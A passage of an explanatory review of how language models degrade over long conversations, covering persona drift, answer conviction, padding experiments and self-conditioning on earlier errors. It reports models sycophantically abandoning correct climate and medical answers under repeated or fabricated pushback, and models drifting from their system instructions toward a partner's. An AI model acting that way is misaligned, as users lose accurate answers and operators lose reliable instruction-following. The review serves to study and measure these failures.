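The score depends on both meaning and wording, so a model that only rewords its answer scores above 0 without having drifted. To correct for this, a tester can ask each question several times before the session starts and use the distances among those answers as the baseline. The score also doesn't distinguish a justified change from a fault. A client who begins anxious and receives good advice ought to sound calmer by turn 15, but the formula counts that as drift. It can also miss real faults, since "I have told my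 wife" and "I haven't told my wife" may lie close together even when the second contradicts the client's story. Reading a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring answers can help a tester find both kinds of error.

Faults in the software can also cause drift. In Luo and Laban's experiment, drift fell when they labelled each earlier message as the model's own or its partner's, without changing the model or the text of the messages. This matters most in tests where a second model plays the user, because a simulated user that starts talking like the assistant no longer tests what the designer intended.

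### Drift in real coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured drift in far longer conversations. They collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, two programming agents. The sessions ran from 28 to 2,484 user turns. An agent may take many steps in a single turn, such as reading a file or running a test. The session the researchers studied most closely had 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps.

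As in the flight task, each question went to a separate copy of the conversation, so it could not influence the rest of the session. For the control, the same question followed meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant) and was not told whether each answer followed the filler or the real session. The **drift gap** is the average grade after the filler minus the average grade after the real session.

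One question is about the model's favourite programming language. A model answered that it had no preferences when asked after the filler, but named Python and gave reasons when asked after the coding session.

The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on the 9,643-step session, nearly all of them at 12 points. The average gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.6 reached 1.00, but at only one point. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 models. Neither the model's maker nor whether it reasons before answering predicted the size of the gap. Among the models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Fable 5.1 was in between.

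All but four of the original models came from companies other than Anthropic, and those models were reading a transcript that Claude had written. Their gap may therefore reflect how readily they adopt another model's manner rather than how they would change over their own sessions.

Across all 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model under test, the average gap was only 0.165. Graders from five model families disagreed about its direction, with some finding drift and others the opposite, and the pooled result was about 1% of the scale. But all of them ranked Haiku and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Measures that need no grader, such as how often an answer contains "as an AI", also changed in the session studied most closely. So there is good evidence that the way models answer shifts, but much weaker evidence about how large or how bad the shift is.

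The models still said they were AI systems when asked, so the change is in their tone and stated preferences. Whether this change matters depends on the task. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, the coding transcript made four Anthropic models break the format more often, and some models from other companies wrote far longer replies. When the models continued the same programming task, the real transcript helped because it contained the file names and error messages they needed.

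Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, did not reliably remove drift. Over 169 compactions, the gap shrank by an average of 0.03, and the researchers had decided beforehand to treat anything within 0.08 as no meaningful change. This rules out a complete reset, but the average gap was 0.165, so a reduction of nearly half would still have counted as no meaningful change.

Drift may persist after compaction because it doesn't depend on the particular history being summarized. Shuffled sessions and transcripts from unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much as the real session did. If any stretch of real agent work has this effect, what remains after compaction may be enough to sustain it.

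### Does drift keep growing?

The gap was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through each session, and then shrank slightly. The main experiments gave models a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, so late snapshots contained no more text than early ones, which by itself favours a flat curve. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with the full text and found the same pattern. In the first 1,500 steps of one session, some models drifted almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly changed.

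In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had already argued that drift levels off. They studied three open models over eight to ten turns. In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user kept asking for a more conversational style. In the other, the models played customers in τ-bench's airline and shopping tasks, so this part of the study concerns drift in simulated users.

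Their measure compares the model with GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation. At each point in a reply, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The **Kullback–Leibler divergence** adds up the disagreement:

D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) ÷ p(y))

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y, and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. If the tested model gives "hotel" 0.8 and "hostel" 0.2, while GPT-4.1 gives each 0.5, D is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. D is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical. Two models with different writing styles will disagree from the first turn, so only the change in D over the session can count as drift.

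Dongre and colleagues propose that a kind of restoring force pulls D back towards a stable level. They fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + random variation

If b is negative, values above the stable level D* = −a ÷ b tend to fall and values below it tend to rise. For Llama 3.1 70B on the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so D* was about 14.8. The equation predicts a fall of about 5.5 after a value of 20 and a rise of about 5 after a value of 10.

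However, a negative b is weak evidence for a restoring force. If D were a fresh random number around 15 at every turn, with no such force, an unusually high value would still usually be followed by a lower one, because most values are lower, and b would be about −1. The three values of b without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43.

Steady growth can also produce a negative b. If D rises by c per turn and the random variation has variance σ², the expected slope is roughly

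b = −σ² ÷ (σ² + c²V)

where V is the variance of the turn numbers. Eight turns give seven changes, starting from turns 1 to 7, so V is 4. With a rise of 1 per turn and a standard deviation of 4, b is −16 ÷ (16 + 4) = −0.8. The fitted line would suggest a stable level even though D had grown by 7 over the conversation and was still growing. In one condition with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, that would make D swing further from the supposed stable level at every turn.

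The curves themselves are better evidence. They stayed within a fairly narrow band, which supports levelling off over eight to ten turns. Ding and colleagues' results extend the finding to thousands of steps, though with a different measure. A stable level can still be poor. On τ-bench, a language model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their goals and characters, and they averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5. Reminders lowered D in most cases and raised these ratings.

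The invented figures below show what a tester should expect to see under each account.

| Turn | Drift accumulates | Drift levels off | Drift sets in at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 9 |

At turn 10, the three are almost impossible to tell apart. Separating them requires measurements in the first few turns and well beyond the tenth. Plotting each turn's score is also better than plotting a running average, which flattens as a conversation goes on because each new turn has less influence on it. If drift sets in early, a limit on session length has to be very short to prevent it.

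### Sticking to an answer or switching

A model should also keep a correct answer throughout a long conversation, unless the user gives it a good reason to change. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test of both behaviors, which they call **stick-or-switch**. They used multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and from a set of difficult published cases.

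The model first chooses between two answers. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another option and asks whether it wants to stick to its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches wrongly or the options run out. The researchers measured three things:

- **Positive conviction** is the share of questions on which the model picks the correct answer and keeps it to the end.
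- **Negative conviction** is the same for "none of the above", after the researchers have removed the correct answer from the options.
- **Flexibility** is how often a model that has chosen "none of the above" accepts the correct answer when it appears. The researchers compare this with how often it accepts another wrong one.

Conviction after T turns is

C(T) = number of questions with the right choice at every turn up to T ÷ number of questions

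Switching to a wrong answer even once makes the model fail the question, so small risks add up. If a model's first answer is right 95% of the time and it has a 10% chance of giving in to each of three later wrong suggestions, its final accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9³, or about 69%.

These are some of the MedQA results, in percent. The first two columns of numbers compare accuracy when all options arrive together with positive conviction at the end of the conversation.

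| Model | All options at once | End of conversation | Accepts wrong suggestion | Accepts correct suggestion | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 4.2 | 93.1 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4 | 70.8 | 28.7 | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 38.5 | 91.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.6 | 42.6 | 35.8 | 79.5 | 43.7 |
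| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 49.2 | 47.7 | −1.5 |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 36.3 | 65.7 | 29.3 |

Guo and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a "conversation tax". It averages 16.4 points on MedQA, but 7.6 without the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3. Those three models all finished at about 6% on MedQA and about 13% on the other two sets of questions. Tossing a coin at every step would give 6.25% after four choices and 12.5% after three. Results this close to chance, and this similar across models of very different sizes, may point to a problem with how these models handled the reply format.

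Guo and colleagues describe most of the models as tending towards **blind switching**, accepting right and wrong suggestions at about the same rate. That fits the three Qwen 3 models and a few very small ones. The others accepted correct suggestions clearly more often than wrong ones, though many still accepted far too many wrong ones. Both GPT models accepted far more wrong suggestions on the difficult published cases than on MedQA. On those cases, GPT-4o accepted 94.4% of correct suggestions and 53.0% of wrong ones, compared with 92.9% and 20.1% for GPT-5.2, so a test that offered only correct suggestions would have ranked GPT-4o slightly higher.

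A test of conviction alone can be just as misleading. A model that guesses at the first choice and then never switches would end with 50% accuracy, well above what it would score by guessing among four or five options. This may be why some very small models seemed to improve in conversation.

Models stuck with "none of the above" less often than with a correct answer. By the end of the MedQA conversations, GPT-5.2 still gave the correct answer on 89.8% of questions but "none of the above" on only 69.5%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 80.0% and 41.0%. The paper also reports that abstention rates fell by an average of 32.4 points compared with a single message, but these drops are unreliable because the baseline column in the abstention table exactly repeats figures from the accuracy table.

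The user in this test never argues or insists. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and the follow-up presents switching answers and keeping the original as equal options. Real patients are likely to explain why they suspect something else, which could help a model or mislead it.

### When the user keeps disagreeing

Agreeing with the user against the evidence is called **sycophancy**. To recognise it, a tester has to decide how much the user's disagreement is worth as evidence. Suppose that a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and that users object to 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

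(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75

When a user first objects, the model should be less certain and perhaps check its answer, but it should not switch. Repeating the objection without a new argument adds very little evidence, since a user who is wrong is about as likely to repeat it as one who is right. A model that resists at first but gives way at the fifth repetition has switched because the user persisted.

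UNESCO and University College London tested whether models keep correct answers about climate science under pressure in a November 2026 report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* According to a UN News account carried by Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and the researchers could persuade some models to deny that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, adds that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

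Of the correct answers that changed, about 80% changed at the first objection. If 33 of 100 correct answers changed, for example, about 26 would have changed at the first objection and 7 under all the later pressure. A test with a single objection would therefore have found most of the changes. This doesn't show that forged evidence is a weak form of pressure, because it was used only after the answers that were easiest to overturn had already changed.

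This test challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changes its answer when challenged would have got a perfect score. The test should also include wrong answers that the user challenges in the same words.

Pressure over many turns may do more harm when it adapts to the model. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, summarizes other 2026 work in which many models give in at the first objections in medical conversations, while in general conversations the share of models that collapse under adaptive pressure keeps rising over the turns. This difference is likely because a fixed script runs out of new arguments, while an adaptive opponent can look for the weak point in each reply. One of the studies it cites also found that fabricated sources made models more sycophantic when they came with the question, but less so once the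 model had answered.

A long session also gives the user more chances to reveal an opinion before asking a question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used general-knowledge questions to compare wrong opinions stated in one round with wrong opinions spread over several. All three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, were more sycophantic after several rounds. Pushback with no content changed 0.8% of Gemma's answers and 38.6% of Llama's. For Llama, that was more than the 32.8% that changed after a wrong opinion in a single round.

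The extra rounds made the context longer but also added more of the user's opinion, so the study can't show that a longer user context is harmful in itself. To test this, a tester could state an opinion once, just before the question, and make it wrong in half of the conversations and correct in the other half. Within each half, only the amount of earlier neutral conversation about the user should vary. If the model accepts more of both kinds of opinion as the history grows, it has become more compliant, but if it accepts more of the correct ones only, the longer history has helped.

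## Is input length the cause?

The simplest explanation for a long chat that goes wrong is that the input is too long. This is plausible because attention weights add up to one, so every extra token competes for weight with the sentence about steep streets. The distance between that sentence and the latest question also grows, and the model may have had little training on such distances. This explanation would apply to every long session, whatever its subject, unlike explanations that depend on what the user or the model wrote.

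The **padding control** tests it. The tester takes a task that the model can do in a short prompt, keeps the question and all the relevant facts, adds filler and compares the scores. With a third score, from a real session of the same length, the tester can estimate

share of the loss due to length = (short score − padded score) ÷ (short score − long-session score)

If a model scores 90 on the short prompt, 84 on the padded one and 60 in the real session, length accounts for 6 of the 30 points lost, or 20%. The estimate will be too high if the filler also distracts the model.

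### When the model can find the facts

A model might answer a padded prompt wrongly only because it overlooks a fact. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out. They used school maths problems, multiple-choice questions, Python functions and a simple task of adding three of 50 listed variables. Each prompt gave the facts first, then up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays, then the question. To test retrieval, they had the model copy out the facts and the question in a separate run, and they counted any difference from the original as a failure.

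Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the multiple-choice questions perfectly, with or without 30,000 tokens of filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63% without the filler to 39% with it.

The paper covers five models and gives the range of losses as 13.9% to 85%, but both figures match results for the two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The losses are in percentage points. Retrieval was not always perfect. On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral's copying score fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of its context window.

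Du and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, which carry almost no meaning. They masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which left the facts as far from the question as before. Finally, they put the blanks first and the facts right before the question. The table shows the points lost with 30,000 tokens of filler. Starting scores varied a little between experiments, and the first column comes from the essay experiment.

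| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays in between | Blanks in between | Masked filler in between | Blanks first, facts next to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding variables | 96 | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| Llama, maths | 88 | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63 | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Llama, code | 57 | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| Mistral, adding variables | 68 | 66 | 28 | 34 | 17 |
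| Mistral, maths | 71 | 34 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Mistral, code | 35 | 35 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 66 | 41 | 24 | 26 | 14 |

Blanks did much less damage than essays in the same place, so a good part of the original loss came from the content of the filler. But about a third of that loss remained when the filler was blank and the facts stood next to the question. This is the best evidence that length does harm by itself, although 30,000 blank spaces are a strange input, which may have caused part of the remaining loss.

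In the masked condition, the model could attend only to the facts and the question, exactly as in the short prompt, but it still lost 26 points on average. Distance can explain that loss, while competition for attention can't. Du and colleagues connect the loss with a bias that models acquire in training towards certain positions.

The large commercial models held up much better, though Du and colleagues tested them only with blanks. After 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and gained 6 on maths. A Claude Sonnet model lost about 5 or 6 points on three tasks and 68 on multiple choice. Its multiple-choice score fell to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so refusals or a problem with the answer format seem more likely than lost ability. Two of Claude's four rows contain identical numbers, which suggests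 a copying error.

### Padding in newer models

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ran the padding control on five reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026. They placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, labelled as old data, before a hard maths problem. The whole problem came after the filler, so the model didn't need to find anything in the plays. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent without and with the filler, and the change in the length of its reasoning about the problem.

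| Model | Olympiad maths | Graduate-level science | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 85.1 → 82.1 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 84.1 → 82.6 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 78.3 → 57.6 | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 89.6 → 89.6 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 81.6 → 78.0 | −21% |

The effect persists in newer models but is mostly small. With 400 maths problems, a drop of two or three points could be due to chance. The researchers broke down the results by difficulty for two models, Gemma and gpt-oss, and found that the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems.

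All five models reasoned less when the prompt was longer. The researchers looked more closely at three models and found that filler barely changed how soon a first candidate answer appeared. Most of the missing reasoning was the checking that normally follows that answer.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the filler itself causes the early stop. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, cut the last 64 tokens and let the model continue from there. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler. Because the reasoning up to the cut was identical, the difference must come from the filler.

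They also took reasoning that two models had written with the plays in the prompt and added a sentence telling the model to check everything again. With the plays still there, Gemma's maths score rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When the researchers removed the plays but kept the reasoning, the score reached 71.8%, nearly the score without filler. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less, reaching 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them.

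This is good causal evidence that extra text can hurt a recent model. It is weaker evidence that the harm grows in proportion to length, because on an easier set of problems a few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and much longer filler shortened it by about 50%. A single earlier exchange could also hurt more than the Shakespeare plays. On the science questions, Gemma scored 78.5% after one unrelated problem and its solution, and 82.6% after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Kimi K2 Thinking showed the same pattern, but gpt-oss-120b showed the reverse.

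Models can still solve easy problems when the input contains a lot of padding. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, gave nine models school maths problems padded with up to 64,000 tokens of other solved problems. When the problem to solve came last, accuracy stayed between 86% and 100% at every length.

When the problem was in the middle, however, the type of filler mattered. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8% when the filler was solved problems, but did not fall at all when it was encyclopedia and news text. The length and position were the same, so the content of the filler caused the difference. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a filler problem, which suggests that the models were often solving the wrong problem.

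Three of the four newer models in the study did well when the filler was solved problems, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points when it was unsolved problems. Each score comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. In a chat, the latest request is at the end of the input, which is the favourable position, but the remark about steep streets is in the middle, among other remarks about hotels and streets.

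### Length and difficulty together

Longer tasks are often harder too, so a statistical analysis can easily attribute the effects of both length and difficulty to length alone. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) show how this happens in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Prolog is a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules. The models they tested had to decide whether a statement followed from a given program. A problem's depth is the number of rules in its longest chain of reasoning. The programs grew with depth, from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22.

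In a regression for four open models, length accounted for most of the loss, and the effect of depth was not significant. But length and depth were correlated at 0.97, so the regression could hardly separate their effects. The researchers therefore wrote new programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked questions of different depths about each one.

| Depth | Accuracy when programs grow with depth | Program length | Accuracy with programs of 2,604 tokens |
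|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 133 tokens | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 351 tokens | 77% |
| 10 | 70% | 2,543 tokens | 68% |

At depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, the longer program lowered the score by about 14 points. With the length held constant, increasing the depth from 0 to 10 lowered it by about 17. Both effects were now significant and similar in size.

Even this design doesn't isolate length completely. The extra text consisted of rules and facts that resembled the relevant ones, so some of the 14 points must be due to distraction. Two of the four models also tended to run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Still, 2,600 tokens is only about six turns of the Lisbon chat, so for some tasks performance may start to decline early.

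### Does attention to the instructions fade?

The best-known account of how length could weaken an instruction comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. (A different group reran the sharded tasks in 2026.) Li's group had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." After each round, they asked a test question in a separate branch of the conversation and scored the reply with a short program. Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted substantially from its instructions within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instructions.

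To look for a cause, the researchers measured the share of attention that falls on the system prompt. If the prompt has s tokens, and α(t, i) is the weight that token i receives when the model has read t tokens, the share is

π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, s)

If the model spread its attention evenly, π(t) would be s ÷ t, which falls a little with every token. A 100-token prompt would get 50% at token 200, 25% at token 400 and 10% at token 1,000. Instead, the measured share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Simple dilution therefore doesn't fit, even in the study that made fading attention a popular explanation. Li and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to suggest that the language model's own text stays close to what came before, while the user's messages bring in something new.

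The measurements come from 12 conversations and cover only one attention head, one of many attention calculations in LLaMA2-7B. The drift results come from larger models. Li and colleagues say they observed fading attention and drift occurring together, which does not show that one causes the other.

They then tested a method called **split-softmax**, which replaces π with π to the power k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest of the attention to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 9% becomes 30%. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better, though it somewhat lowered the model's general knowledge scores. But extra attention might strengthen any instruction, even one weakened by something other than lost attention. Early in the conversation, split-softmax worked better than repeating the system prompt, but it worked worse later, when the original share had fallen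 furthest.

A stronger test would keep the share at its first-round level throughout the conversation and check whether the drift disappears. It would also lower the share in the first round to its eighth-round level and check whether drift appears at once. As a control, it would change the attention to another part of the text by the same amount.

Yang and colleagues give a related explanation for why most models did worse on their basketball and ice hockey conversations when the same record was split over 20 turns. They point to **attention sinks**, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Every chat message ends with a special marker, so more turns add more markers. In Qwen2.5-7B, these markers took up a noticeable part of the attention. In one example, the attention on a relevant line about a missed shot fell from 0.000714 in a single turn to 0.000274 in 20 turns.

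That is a 2.6-fold drop, but it comes from plots of one small model, and the researchers did not intervene on the markers. A sink may be harmless if it only absorbs attention the model doesn't need. Blocking attention to the markers, or replacing the markers, would show whether accuracy recovers.

Newer results also suggest that faded attention is not the only problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in conversations of 28 messages. Repeating the full role description before some replies reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38%. A new instruction of two to four sentences about the specific behaviour that had slipped reduced it by 87%. If faded attention to the role description were the only cause, repeating the description should have worked about as well. However, the comparison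 favours the short instruction, because that instruction drew on the questionnaire the researchers used to score drift.

Leins and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Robinette and colleagues that gives instructions and the rest of the context separate attention pathways. Such a method could be used to run the missing test if it held the share constant over a session instead of just raising it.

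### Short sessions and personal subjects

Some failures appear before the input is long enough to have much effect. Splitting a complex task over two messages was enough to make GPT-4o much less reliable. Ding and colleagues measured the drift gap in coding sessions against filler of equal length, so length alone cannot explain it.

The subject of a conversation can also matter more than the number of turns. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic partners, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured how far three open models move from their usual role. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant, and recorded its activations. The **Assistant Axis** is the difference between the model's average activations in its normal role and its average activations when playing the characters. A reply's position along this axis shows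 how closely the model is keeping to the assistant role.

The researchers then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The tested models stayed within their normal range in coding and writing help, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern with each of the three simulated users.

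The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model in its role. Emotional confessions, demands that it describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away from that role. If the Lisbon user starts talking about her fear of losing her father at turn 20, any change in the model's manner may be due more to that message than to the 19 turns before it.

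The prediction partly depends on recognising the kind of conversation, because therapy messages look different from coding messages. The conversations had the same maximum number of turns but may have had different numbers of tokens. A simple check would be to send the late, emotional message in a new chat. If the model moves just as far along the axis, the length of the session did not add to the movement. Lu and colleagues also found that movement along the axis does not always mean worse replies. Models were more likely to give harmful answers after leaving their usual role, but some of the alternative roles were harmless.

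### How much length can explain

Results for GPT-4o allow a rough estimate of the effect of input length, because different researchers tested the model with padding and with sharded conversations. It lost 19.3 points in the September 2026 rerun of the sharded tasks. Most of those conversations were short, except for the summary tasks, which involve long documents. With three to five pieces per task and a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply, the model would usually have written no more than 5,000 tokens.

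Du and colleagues found that adding 7,500 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's score by an average of 2.3 points over four tasks, and by 7 points on the worst of them. At that rate, length would account for about 12% of the loss, or 36% if the worst task is the better guide. The tasks were different and blanks are a mild kind of filler, so these figures only indicate that length is probably a minor cause in short conversations like these.

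Length is a more likely cause when a session runs to tens of thousands of tokens and the user then asks for something that takes long reasoning. Under such conditions, gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points on science questions. Length is a poor explanation for a failure at turn 2, or for the plateau in the flight task, which began within the first few rounds.

For the Lisbon chat, the tester can put the remark about steep streets in a new prompt, add descriptions of hotels that the user has already accepted until the prompt reaches 12,800 tokens, and ask for the plan. If the model avoids the hills in this test, shortening the context is unlikely to be the main repair needed. Deleting the model's earlier replies is a less clear test of length because it shortens the chat by nine tenths but may also remove mistakes that mislead the model.

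## Are the model's own earlier answers the cause?

The padding control leaves out the **assistant history**, the model's own earlier replies, which make up about nine tenths of the Lisbon chat by turn 30. If the model guesses at turn 2 that the travellers will rent a car, the guess becomes part of the input at turn 3, where nothing marks it as a guess. The model may then treat the guess as fact and plan day trips around the car, and by turn 5 several replies depend on that guess.

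*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example of this feedback loop. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, received a school maths problem in pieces. In the problem, John has an 80-foot tree and wants to know what he will earn by selling it as planks. Given only the height, the model assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume.

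| What the user adds | What the model calculates | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| The tree is 80 feet tall | 44.2 cubic feet | 80 feet |
| 80% of it is usable | 35.4 cubic feet | 64 feet |
| He cuts it into 4-foot logs | 16.3 logs | 16 logs |
| Each log makes 5 planks | 81.5 planks | 80 planks |
| Each plank sells for $1.20 | $97.80 | $96 |

The diameter the model invented would not have changed the answer by itself, because it cancels out when the model divides the usable volume by the volume of one log. But the first volume should have been about 43.6 cubic feet, and the model used its wrong figure in every later step instead of going back to the 80 feet. With its earlier replies removed from the context, it answered $96.

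Stronger models make similar mistakes. GPT-5.2 wrote code for a user who wanted to plot data with UMAP, a program that turns complex data into a flat map with visible clusters. The code used the setting "jaccard" to measure the distance between data points. When the user asked for t-SNE instead, another program for the same purpose, GPT-5.2 copied the setting into the new code, although Huang and colleagues report that it is incompatible with the t-SNE method used there. In another chat, GPT-5.2 invented the locations of several parts of a charting library. After the user posted the correct usage, GPT-5.2 replied "You're right" and corrected the function names but kept the invented locations.

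Single cases like these are weak evidence about the cause, because a model that answers a second time may do better by luck.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the loop under controlled conditions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. The user named one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

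Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the session went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and tested the model at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from something else, such as the session's length. If accuracy falls as the share of errors rises, the errors also contribute to the loss.

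Both length and earlier errors reduced accuracy. Length hardly affected the largest models tested, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues call this effect **self-conditioning**.

Self-conditioning is different from the ordinary accumulation of slips. If a model has a constant probability p of getting each turn right, its chance of completing H turns without an error is p to the power H. That chance falls to one half at

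H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If a model gets each turn right with probability p = 0.99, its chance of finishing without an error falls to one half after about 69 turns (H). A model can therefore fail most tasks longer than that even if its earlier errors don't cause later ones. A tester who suspects that they do has to check whether p falls after an error.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not have the same effect, so the benefit may come from how reasoning models are trained or from removing old reasoning from the context.

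However, reasoning probably won't fix the problem in general. In the running-total task, the model can recalculate the total because every word and number stays in the context, but conversations are often less orderly. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much performance as other models in sharded conversations, and GPT-5.2 made the coding mistakes above with reasoning on.

Some kinds of behaviour also carry over more than others. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama 3.1 that held the question fixed and varied what the model had done just before. Refusals and sycophantic answers tended to repeat, while made-up facts carried over much less.

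### Real chats with a shorter history

If a model's earlier replies mostly mislead it, removing them should improve ordinary conversations. Huang and colleagues tested this on 350 real chats of five to ten turns from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareLM. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions.

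GPT-5 compared each reduced-history answer with the full-history answer, in random order, and picked the better one or declared a tie. It judged quality and staying on topic separately. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the reduced history as with the full one, or better.

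| What the model reads before the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| Only the last user message and reply | 3 | 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The summaries and the last exchange often matched or beat the full history while using about an eighth of the context. The standard for a match was generous, since it included models whose confidence intervals for the two win rates were up to 10 percentage points apart.

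So little was lost partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained, according to GPT-5's classification. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow by starting again from the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% referred to something earlier without such detail. For example, a model can't act on "The second one is wrong" without the text that "the second one" refers to.

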